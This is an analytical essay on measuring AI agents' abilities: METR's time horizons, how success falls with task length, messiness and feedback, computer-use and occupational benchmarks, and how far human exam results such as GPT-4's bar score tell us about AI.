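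The longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the effect, even though they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for Qwen. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct 24th answer and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task.

In this experiment, steps that the model could do became harder because they were part of a longer task. Adding up the risks of each step as if they were independent leaves out this effect. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so we don't know how large the effect is for a leading agent writing software, but the experiment shows that the independence assumption can fail.

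### What extra time buys

People usually do better on a hard problem if they have longer to work on it. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that later became part of METR's suite, was an early comparison with AI in 2024. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The 32 hours covered several attempts, so part of that last gain came from taking the best one.

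*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, argues that the main difference between people and AI is that human scores keep rising with more time, while an AI's scores level off once a task is beyond its horizon. In July 2026, a review of ability measures by METR (2026) still drew the curves that way and described the pattern as accurate for most tasks at the time, though it said this could change.

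Agents have become much better at using large budgets since 2024. According to the METR review, the UK's AI Security Institute had to limit an agent's budget to 2.5 million tokens in one evaluation because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a horizon. The review also cites a comparison by McFadyen and colleagues of how successive generations of models use computing power. Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and to a lesser extent by using less computing power to reach the same results.

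The benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on whether the agent can check its work. AlphaCode, an early programming system, went from solving almost none of its problems on the first try to more than 15% with a thousand tries and more than 30% with a million, according to a paper that METR quotes. When no program can check whether an answer is correct, methods such as taking a majority vote stop helping after several hundred tries. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found the same pattern in AI companies' own engineering work. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment.

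Kwa and colleagues gave each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off, so a larger budget would have made little difference. If success keeps rising with spending, a horizon means little unless the budget is stated too. For such cases, METR (2026) has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value than agents. Its test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents had begun to compete by April 2026, when METR (2026) counted four recent contributions credited to them.

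### Mistakes and memory

Someone who makes mistakes every day can still finish a year-long project by catching most of them. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate and repairs a share *c* of them before they do lasting damage, its horizon in Ord's model is proportional to 1/(1 − *c*). Raising *c* from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A modest improvement in checking could therefore account for several doublings.

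Some direct evidence suggests that this ability has improved. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at changing course after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat what had just failed. Both still had trouble when the environment gave no feedback on whether they were on the right track. More recently, according to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 5 spends less effort on dead ends and matches earlier performance with 26% fewer steps on average.

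Recovery also depends on remembering what has already happened. AI Futures Project recommends watching an early-2025 version of Claude play Pokémon. It spent hours in parts of the game that a person finishes in minutes, went round in loops and seemed to forget where it was. People forget things too, but they learn the layout of a place as they walk through it and write things down when a project gets too big to remember. An agent can also make up for some of its forgetting if it keeps good notes and reads them at the right moment.

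Learning during a task matters more as tasks get longer, because a month-long job usually requires knowledge that nobody had at the start. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this on a small scale by putting an AI into unfamiliar games with no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by experiment. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, against 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The games are far shorter than a month of work, but such a jump between successive models suggests that AI's limited ability to learn during a task is not fixed.

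### Rare feedback in training

Another proposed cause is how AI learns. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Cotra introduced the "effective horizon length" of a training problem. This is how much data a model must process, on average, before its developers can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is roughly the amount of data a person takes in per second.

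When a model learns to predict the next word, every word gives immediate feedback, so the effective horizon is very short. It is much longer for running a company, where the consequences of a decision may take years to appear and depend partly on luck, and the most important decisions may come up only once or twice. Training on such problems is slow even with unlimited computers. AI Futures Project points out that practising a ten-hour video game a billion times would take ten billion hours.

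People don't get a billion tries at long tasks either. The post suggests that they manage because evolution prepared their ancestors for long pursuits, such as finding mates and avoiding predators, and because they learn more than AI does from each example. If so, long tasks are harder for AI partly because it lacks training on them, a problem that hardly affects people. A company founder may find the tenth year of the job no harder than the first, while an AI may never have had useful training on anything like a ten-year job.

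Effective horizon length is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon, but a task can be short by one measure and long by the other. An email meant to keep an important customer may take five minutes to write, but it may take two years to find out whether it worked. A program that takes a month to write may have tests that a computer can run in a minute. If sparse feedback is the main obstacle, AI should find it easier to learn to write the program than the email, even though the program takes much longer to write.

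METR's June finding fits that prediction, since the days- or weeks-long projects that agents could finish were ones where progress was easy to verify. The finding doesn't establish training as the cause, because easy verification also helps an agent while it is working. Either effect would make a horizon measured on automatically scored tasks longer than one measured on other work.

### Whether long work splits into short pieces

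Cotra suspects that many long software projects are partly like METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which is long only because it contains many short tasks. Several people couldn't usefully split up fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. A day-long job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. Several people can often finish a month-long job faster than one person can, and companies almost always divide work that would take one person years.

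METR (2026) describes its horizon in terms of serial human labour, meaning work that has to happen in order. One person and a team need nearly the same time to finish a one-hour task, but their times can be very different for a project of several years. METR's Tom Cunningham has therefore suggested that the time a large team needs may be a better guide to difficulty. If that is right, an AI's horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, could start to grow much faster without a sudden change in its underlying ability.

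In the extreme case, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some would manage and divide up the work, others would do the parts, and all would rely on good records instead of a shared memory. Cotra doubts this would fully work. People benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that a task list can't capture, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months.

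"Consistently" is also a demanding condition. If a project has 50 week-long pieces that all have to work, agents with a 99% chance of completing each piece will complete the project 61% of the time. At 90% per piece, they will succeed about once in 200 attempts. A manager who could spot each failure and try again would do much better, but only if the second try had a fair chance of working. The agreement between repeated runs suggests that a second try would often fail too, and that the manager would then need to find another way of doing that piece or ask a person.

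### Is time a measure of difficulty at all?

Adam Scholl thinks time is a poor unit for measuring how hard a task is. Claude Shannon needed about five years to develop information theory, the mathematics of communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but few people would conclude that the voyage was 60% as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring an enormous number and talking a head of state out of a war would all take a long time, but for unrelated reasons. Scholl also thinks a measure of AI agency should help describe differences between people, since people are the only capable agents we know well, and a time horizon doesn't seem to explain what set Isaac Newton apart.

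AI Futures Project uses time horizons in its own forecasts, but it also observes that the length of people's work is a poor guide to their skill. A poor programmer writes bad programs, whether short or long, and teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play.

One reply is that AI may have different bottlenecks from people. Nearly every adult can keep track of a project for a week, but AI systems may differ greatly in this ability, as in those that a law exam leaves out. This is a convincing answer to Scholl's test, but it supports horizons only if keeping track of long work is what limits AI. The repeated runs suggest that much of the limit comes from specific things that a given model can't do.

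The other reply is that a measure can be useful for prediction without describing anything fundamental. Developers found that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as they add data and computing power, and that models with lower error tend to do better on many useful tasks. Nobody derived these relationships from first principles. Scholl accepts the general point and cites Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns, as a measure that looks odd but turned out to be useful. The remaining disagreement is about how far ahead people can forecast from a horizon, given that METR's tasks are mostly simple and precisely specified.

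Scholl's doubts seem stronger here. Human time can predict AI success on software tasks because several causes of difficulty usually increase together as those tasks get longer. There are more chances to make a mistake, more things to remember, and more places where a missing ability could matter. On much longer projects, these causes may no longer increase together. An AI that learned to divide up its work might go from a horizon of weeks to one of years with little other improvement. Even then, its horizon would be weak evidence of whether it could have done what Shannon did, because nobody could have written the instructions for that task, or a program to mark it, before he had finished.

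## How well human time predicts AI success in different kinds of work

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, where human time predicts AI success well. When Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation. A horizon for bookkeeping or booking flights is useful only if human time predicts success there too, and the success-duration slope measures how well it does. If the slope is steep, AI goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over a fairly narrow range of task lengths, and the horizon marks where that happens. The horizon is not very informative when the slope is flat, because AI then does about as well on week-long tasks as on hour-long ones.

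### From minutes to difficulty

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the size of each step from the data.

They used item response theory, so a task that only the strongest AIs can do counts as hard, however little time it takes a person. This works best if AIs roughly agree about which tasks are hard, and they do. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, any two models' results correlate at about 0.73 on average. The central formula is

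log-odds = *a* − *β* · *d*

where *a* is the AI's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty and *β* is the same for every AI. The difficulty *d* is in turn a function of human time, *f*(log₂ *t*), plus random variation between families of similar tasks and between single tasks. The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which in this case can bend but never turn downward. METR's method amounts to assuming that *f* is a straight line.

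To find an AI's 50% horizon, Nguyen and Fithian work out the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success, then use the curve to find the human time that matches that difficulty. The curve is flat from two to 30 minutes, so solving only a few more tasks might raise an AI's horizon from three minutes to 25.

They don't establish why the curve is flat there. One possible cause is the time people spend reading instructions, which METR saw in its recordings. Another is that human times for short jobs are erratic. METR timed four bug fixes from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, that annotators had all estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. A third possibility is that METR's suite shifts from single-step questions to small projects at about one minute, where Kwa and colleagues noticed a sudden drop in success. If even the smallest project needs most of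 the skills that a half-hour one does, difficulty would jump at that point and then level off.

Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their bent curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the correction matters more for models from 2023 and 2024 than for current ones.

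Fithian and Nguyen also plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them into minutes, and rescaled the plot to fit METR's as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and their own horizons. They think this is because an ability estimate draws on an AI's results on every task, so one flat stretch hardly affects it.

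METR's plot therefore seems to be a very good record of how ability at these software tasks has grown. The times on its vertical axis are less reliable, at least between two and 30 minutes. The pattern also may not continue for tasks longer than a day, where the curve could flatten or steepen again, and a straight-line fit would not show the change.

### Text tasks from many occupations

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks that a language model might help a worker finish in at least 10% less time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then turned these into scenarios of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed. The task might be to write a plan, a letter or an analysis that someone in the relevant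 occupation would produce.

The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers to a scenario on a scale of 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task takes a person. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits, and the main analysis counts 7 or more as a success.

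The first version of the study, in March 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations, and the July version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. Models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. The July curve predicts 68% success on tasks that take a person 10 minutes, 62% at 100 minutes and 55% at 1,000 minutes (about two working days).

The title contrasts two ways for automation to arrive. If the slope is steep, AI improves on a narrow band of tasks at a time, like a wave, and can go from failing at a job's tasks to doing them competently within a year or so. If the slope is flat, AI gets gradually better at everything, like a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues found the second pattern, with newer models beating older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Larger models, however, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

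The slope also varies between job families. It is steepest in personal care and service, at −0.39 log-odds for each tenfold increase in time, followed by architecture and engineering at −0.34. Among healthcare practitioners it is −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero despite more than 5,000 evaluations. The slope is clearly negative in 11 of the 22 families. The differences between families have shrunk as the data have grown. In March the steepest slope was −0.93, so some of the apparent variation between occupations was probably chance.

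### The slopes in one unit

Mertens and colleagues measure slopes per tenfold increase in human time, while METR uses doublings. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so GPT-5's METR slope of about 0.56 per doubling becomes 1.88 per tenfold. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average AI's slope on the software suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold. The last column of the table shows what a 60% success rate becomes when a task gets ten times as long.

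| Tasks and AIs | Slope per tenfold increase | 60% success falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, average AI | −2.0 | 17% |
| Software tasks, GPT-5 | −1.88 | 19% |
| Software tasks, all models pooled | −1.08 | 34% |
| Minimum for a meaningful horizon | −0.83 | 40% |
| Text tasks, March 2026 version | −0.31 | 52% |
| Text tasks, July 2026 version | −0.27 | 53% |

The March slope is about a sixth of GPT-5's, and the July slope is about a seventh. The minimum in the table, 0.25 per doubling, comes from METR. If more than half of the models on a benchmark have a slope below it, METR considers the link with human time too weak for a meaningful horizon. The slopes for the text tasks are far below this minimum, even in the steepest job family.

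Horizons computed from such a flat curve are very unstable. In March, Mertens and colleagues reported that the leading models of spring 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours. With the coefficients in the July version, the 50% point is about 30 hours. A rise of only about seven percentage points in the predicted success rate on a three-and-a-half-hour task made the horizon roughly nine times as long.

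The same effect makes progress look faster than it is. In the July data the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's usual figures, but the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by only 0.41 a year. On METR's tasks, a doubling time of 131 days and a slope of 0.6 per doubling imply a rise of about 1.7 a year, four times as much. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to report success rates. They found that the leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the pace continues, they project 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030, which they regard as the fast end of what is likely.

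### What could flatten the slope

Part of the gap in the table is an artefact of pooling AIs with different horizons. Suppose two AIs both have a slope of 2.0, one with a horizon of one minute and the other with a horizon of 100 minutes. Their average success rate is 74% on one-minute tasks, 50% on ten-minute tasks and 26% on 100-minute tasks. A single curve through those averages has a slope of only about 1.05, because at any length one of the AIs is usually far from its horizon. This is probably why Mertens and colleagues got −1.08 when they re-estimated METR's data, which cover models from GPT-2 to o3. Their own slope is a quarter as steep as that figure, rather than a seventh.

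Pooling the models doesn't explain the rest. Curves fitted separately to each model in the survey were, with few exceptions, no steeper than the pooled one. Mixing occupations didn't flatten the result either. Controlling for occupation made the slope shallower, at −0.17, because occupations with long tasks also tend to have lower success rates. Architecture and engineering tasks, for example, average 21 hours and a 55% success rate, against 1.3 hours and 68% in healthcare support. The remaining explanation is the mixture effect that Zhao analysed, in which tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty that length predicts little. Written work within one occupation may well vary more in this way than METR's software tasks.

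Errors in the human times would also flatten the slope. METR timed people doing most of its tasks, but here one worker estimated how long an imagined job would take. Mertens and colleagues simulated such errors and found that workers' estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. They call errors that large implausible.

That simulation seems too reassuring. It treats the reported times as exact and adds errors to them, but the spread of those times already includes any errors the workers made. Allowing for this, a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough. Three-quarters of the variation in reported length would then be error, which is hard to believe when the tasks run from half an hour to several days. But a typical error of a factor of two is quite believable, and would put the true slope at about −0.5.

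Inconsistent judging also flattens the curve, because randomly failing some good answers and passing some bad ones moves success rates at every length toward 50%. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors score code changes, the contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. If the survey's judges were equally inconsistent, the true slope would be about a third steeper than measured. Carelessness is probably not a large part of the problem, since judges who passed all four attention checks gave the same slope as those who failed one. Correcting for both timing errors and inconsistent judging could steepen the slope from −0.27 to nearly −0.7, still well short of −1.08.

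The pass mark is lenient, but its strictness affects the level of the curve more than the slope. For a typical task of two and three-quarter hours, the success rate on the March curves is 60% for minimally sufficient work, 49% for average work and 26% for superior work. The slopes are −0.31, −0.30 and −0.23, so stricter marking made the curve slightly flatter.

The remaining possible explanation is the tasks themselves, since a 150-word scenario with a 700-word answer can hardly contain a week of work. A person who spends a week on a safety plan may spend most of it inspecting the building, chasing colleagues for figures and finding out what the client wants. The scenario supplies the results of that work, so the AI only has to write the plan. The human time therefore measures a longer job than the one the AI was given. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt answers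 to long tasks, making the slope steeper. That would be true if the judges had expected a week's worth of output, but a judge who sees a short scenario may expect only a short answer.

The slope for computer and mathematical occupations, −0.29, supports this explanation because it is close to the average for all jobs, even though much of the work is the kind METR tests. If subject matter were the main cause, this slope should have differed clearly from the average. The main difference seems to be whether a task requires building something that has to work or writing an acceptable page about it.

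In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) also found markedly flatter curves for GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, than for METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. Workers' timing errors can't explain the difference, because the method infers task lengths from AI results. Inconsistent judges can't explain the MLE-bench curve either, because its scoring is automatic. A flat curve can evidently arise without either problem, even in technical work.

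### Mathematics, computer use and video

METR's cross-domain study, from July 2025, applied the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The human times were often rough estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher did 28 of the problems against a clock and got 24 right. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that AI success falls with task length as it usually does on software tasks, so those horizons depend on the relationship between human time and AI success that this section examines.

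Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming competitions were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, close to the software result. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling the length of its trips without human intervention about every 20 months. The range is wider outside these benchmarks. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while a chess engine arguably has a horizon of years.

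The method didn't work for video understanding, because a long video isn't necessarily a long task. Someone looking for the moment when a car turns left can skip through an hour of film in a few minutes. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. METR also tested GPT-4o mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Its success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the true effect could have been zero. A question about three scenes takes much the same reasoning however long the scenes last.

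Human time can also become a weaker predictor of AI success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it seemed to predict success for the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model gets most questions right, its few failures may come from faulty questions or odd gaps in its knowledge, which have little to do with how long the questions take people.

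AI systems have become much better at using computers since then. On the original OSWorld benchmark, people complete about 73% of tasks and take a median of 112 seconds per task. The best systems scored a little over 40% when Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* discussed the benchmark. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

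The lab's new benchmark has 108 much longer workflows, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using a guide, old receipts, bank records and an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the workflows but earned 54.8% of the partial credit. Success still fell as human time rose. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the workflows that take humans less than 45 minutes, fewer than 10% of those that take between about 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones.

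These results suggest a 50% horizon for computer use of very roughly ten minutes in mid-2026. This estimate assumes that a single curve can connect an 84% success rate on two-minute tasks with about 22% on half-hour tasks, even though the models and marking differ. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon at around 12 hours, about 70 times longer. Computer use therefore seems to have improved about as fast as software work, but its horizon is still much shorter. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were not tested and may have changed this.

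The causes of failure have changed too. In the original OSWorld study, which METR cites, more than 75% of a sample of failures included inaccurate mouse clicks. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* mostly clicked accurately, but they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking, and skipped checks. People also find keeping track of a long job harder than clicking a button, so human time may become a better predictor of AI success at computer tasks.

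### Prices and messiness

METR found no significant link between a software job's price range and the success of o1, a model from 2024. Price might be expected to work as a substitute for human time, since clients usually pay more for bigger jobs. The jobs came from SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $1 million in total and up to $32,000 each.

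Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit that finding. It passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the managerial ones, which required choosing the best proposal. It would have earned $403,000, or about 40% of the money, which lies between the two pass rates. If it had failed mainly at expensive jobs, it should have earned less. According to METR, one of its original paper's main authors still had no explanation for the finding in January 2026. Prices also depend on urgency and the client's budget, which may weaken their link with working time, but the lack of any remaining link is surprising.

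Two jobs of the same length can also differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, one point each. A task gets a point if, for example, it comes from real life without simplification, the agent can't easily undo its actions, the agent has to coordinate with something happening in real time, or the agent can waste a limited resource. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to guess a hidden mathematical function, and each test of a guess used up some of a limited resource.

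Each extra point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8.1 percentage points compared with what a task's length alone would predict. The average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each point continued to have the same effect, going from 3 points to 12 would lower the success rate by 73 percentage points, eliminating nearly all of a good model's successes. The effect must shrink at some point, since success can't fall below zero, but METR had no tasks messy enough to show where.

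METR replies that performance on messier tasks improved just as fast. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier half and the messier half. This is decent evidence that mild messiness lowers success rates without slowing their improvement, but it is weak evidence about work with a messiness score of 10 or 12. The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of messiness, because the researchers chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, and those factors may hardly affect later models.

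Software benchmarks can give different trends if they define human time differently. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. By those estimates, Claude 3 Opus's horizon was about one-eighth as long as on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly longer. Among 2024 models, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates understate how long easy fixes take someone new to the code, which would make weaker models look worse than they are and growth look faster.

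### Other measures of difficulty

The simplest alternative is to stop converting results into human time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting ability scores directly when the conversion is in doubt, and Epoch's capability index already combines many benchmarks into such a score. These scores can rank models and show a trend, but few people know what a gain of ten points would let an AI do. For work like video understanding, where task length hardly matters, METR suggests that a plain percentage may be more informative than a time horizon.

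Liu and colleagues estimate how long tasks take humans without timing people on every new benchmark. They estimate each task's difficulty from AI results, then use METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into minutes. On METR's tasks, difficulty and human time are strongly related, with an R² of 0.81. They then predicted human times for Cybench, a set of security puzzles. The R² there was only 0.45, but 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded times. They left out puzzles that no model solved, which are the ones a forecaster would most want to know about.

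The leading models' horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original estimate. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the human times come from METR's tasks. The method also assumes that tasks equally hard for AI take people equally long in every field. That assumption fails badly for computer use. If a two-minute job on a website is as hard for an AI as a two-hour programming task, the method would count it as a two-hour job.

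Another approach is to record several features of each task, such as its length, messiness, required background knowledge and how easily the result can be checked. A feature can only help predict when AI will be able to do a task if it can be measured before then. Cost, meaning wages plus spending on AI, is a promising candidate. It accounts for teams and differences in skill. It would also let baseliners use AI as they normally do, whereas METR's method requires people to work for days without it. But AI prices fall and working methods change, so the cost of the same task would differ from year to year. Researchers would have to keep a separate set of costs for each date, much as statisticians reprice a fixed basket of goods.

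Adding features also requires more data. In January 2026, METR judged that its suite of about 170 tasks could support no more than a couple of additional parameters. Separating the effects of length, messiness and background knowledge would require many more tasks, including short messy ones and long tidy ones. Both are scarce in METR's suite, where longer tasks tend to be messier and very few short ones are messy at all.

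## What a human exam measures when an AI takes it

Working time is a fairly new way of comparing AI with people. Exams are much older, and drawing conclusions from their results requires a larger inference. The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, takes two days, but someone who passes it may practise law for forty years.

We can usually infer a person's wider ability from an exam score because an exam is a sample. If a French teacher picks 20 words at random from a list of 5,000 and a pupil knows 15 of them, the pupil probably knows roughly 3,750 words on the list. The teacher can also guess at skills the test left out. Pupils who know that many words have usually spent years reading and hearing French, so most of them can follow a simple conversation. Similarly, a bar candidate has spent three years at law school, learning to meet deadlines and argue with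 other people as well as the law itself.

If a pupil saw the 20 words the night before, neither inference would hold. For a language model, the second can fail even without cheating, because the model learned law from text rather than at law school.

### How well tests predict people's work

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gives the best-known figure for the correlation between general mental tests and job performance, 0.51. Supervisors' ratings were the main measure of performance. The data covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, and the correlation ranged from 0.23 in unskilled work to 0.58 in professional and managerial work.

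Researchers have adjusted these correlations upward from the raw figures. Employers tend to hire people who did well in selection, so employees differ less in ability than applicants do, and this narrower range of scores hides part of the link with performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the usual adjustment was much too large. About 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whose scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores. But researchers had based the size of the adjustment on the other studies, where the range of scores can be much narrower. The table shows the old and new estimates for four ways of choosing staff.

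| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General mental tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The figure for mental tests may be even lower. The same team's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), cites an analysis of 113 studies from this century that put it at 0.23, perhaps because jobs now involve less manufacturing and more teamwork. But *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the old adjustments and disputes the claim that mental tests predict much less well than researchers had thought.

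Either correlation is useful to an employer who hires many people. When scores and performance both follow bell curves and a firm hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, its average hire will perform like someone at the 81st percentile of applicants if the correlation is 0.51, and at the 71st if it is 0.31. The test is much less informative about a single applicant. Someone who scores at the 90th percentile still has a 22% chance of being a below-average worker if the correlation is 0.51, and a 34% chance if it is 0.31.

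A correlation also describes differences within a group. Schmidt and Hunter's 32,000 employees were all human, so neither 0.51 nor 0.31 measures how well a test predicts an AI's work.

There is less evidence on licensing exams than on hiring tests. Klein (1983), in *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, had 485 bar applicants also take a two-day test of practical legal tasks, and found that the two measured similar but not identical skills. UC Law SF (2025) describes a more recent study of new lawyers in Nevada, which found little correlation between bar scores and competence and led the state's Supreme Court to overhaul its licensing. "Little" may slightly understate the link. First-time scores explained at most 12% of the variation in ratings of the lawyers, a correlation of up to about 0.35. That is similar to the figure for mental tests, and everyone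 in the study had eventually passed the bar, which narrows the range of ability and tends to lower the correlation.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the US medical licensing scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. After controlling for factors such as the patient's age and illness, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. Since 2.7% of the patients died, that means about 1.6 fewer deaths per thousand patients. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1% to 11%, and some of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. Still, the study links exam scores to an outcome that matters, and there is no comparable evidence for AI exam scores.

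### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. The score was 297. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* noted that this beat even Arizona's pass mark of 273, and credited the analysis to law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito.

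A percentile depends on which group of people a score is compared with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that GPT-4's 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, and they scored well below the usual candidates. Against a recent July group, the same score of 297 was at about the 69th percentile (Tech Brew, 2024). Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and that GPT-4's essays alone were at the 42nd.

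GPT-4's percentile drops again when it is compared only with people who passed, because this removes the weakest candidates, who scored below it. Of every 100 first-time takers, 62 score below GPT-4. If 25 of the 100 fail, removing them leaves 37 of the 75 who passed below GPT-4, which puts it at the 49th percentile.

Martínez thinks first-time takers are the fairest comparison for most purposes, and people who passed are the right one for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, VnExpress reported in 2023 in *Stellar or so-so?*. His criticism of the comparison group seems right, but nobody disputed that GPT-4 had passed. It is harder to determine what a pass is worth, and a better comparison group doesn't settle that.

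### Where current models stand

AI models now routinely pass multiple-choice exams in English. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave 14 models a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and all 14 beat the human pass mark of 60%. One of them, MedGemma 4B, has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is very few by current standards. If passing meant that a model had the abilities of a new doctor, MedGemma 4B would have them too, which I doubt. The strongest model also beat the expert score on the licensing questions, but not on a second set of medical exam questions, where experts score 90%.

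Results in finance look similar. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that six models passed mock versions of all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92% on the written answers at the final level.

Results are more mixed where the exam is in another language, covers local law or asks for essays:

- In South Korea, all five proprietary models in *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) passed the medical licensing exam, but only one of nine models built specially for medicine passed the 2022 paper.
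- In Taiwan, five models in *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reached the threshold for the bar exam. None reached the one for judges and prosecutors, which uses the same questions but weights the subjects differently and admits only about the top 5 to 10%.
- In Thailand, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30 on bar essays, about level with the second-best of 42 students, according to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). The pass mark is 15, and five of the eight models scored 12 or less.
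- In India, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the top human candidates on multiple-choice law exams. On written papers for advocates, all five graders in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) gave the human answers a higher total, by between 9 and 50 points.

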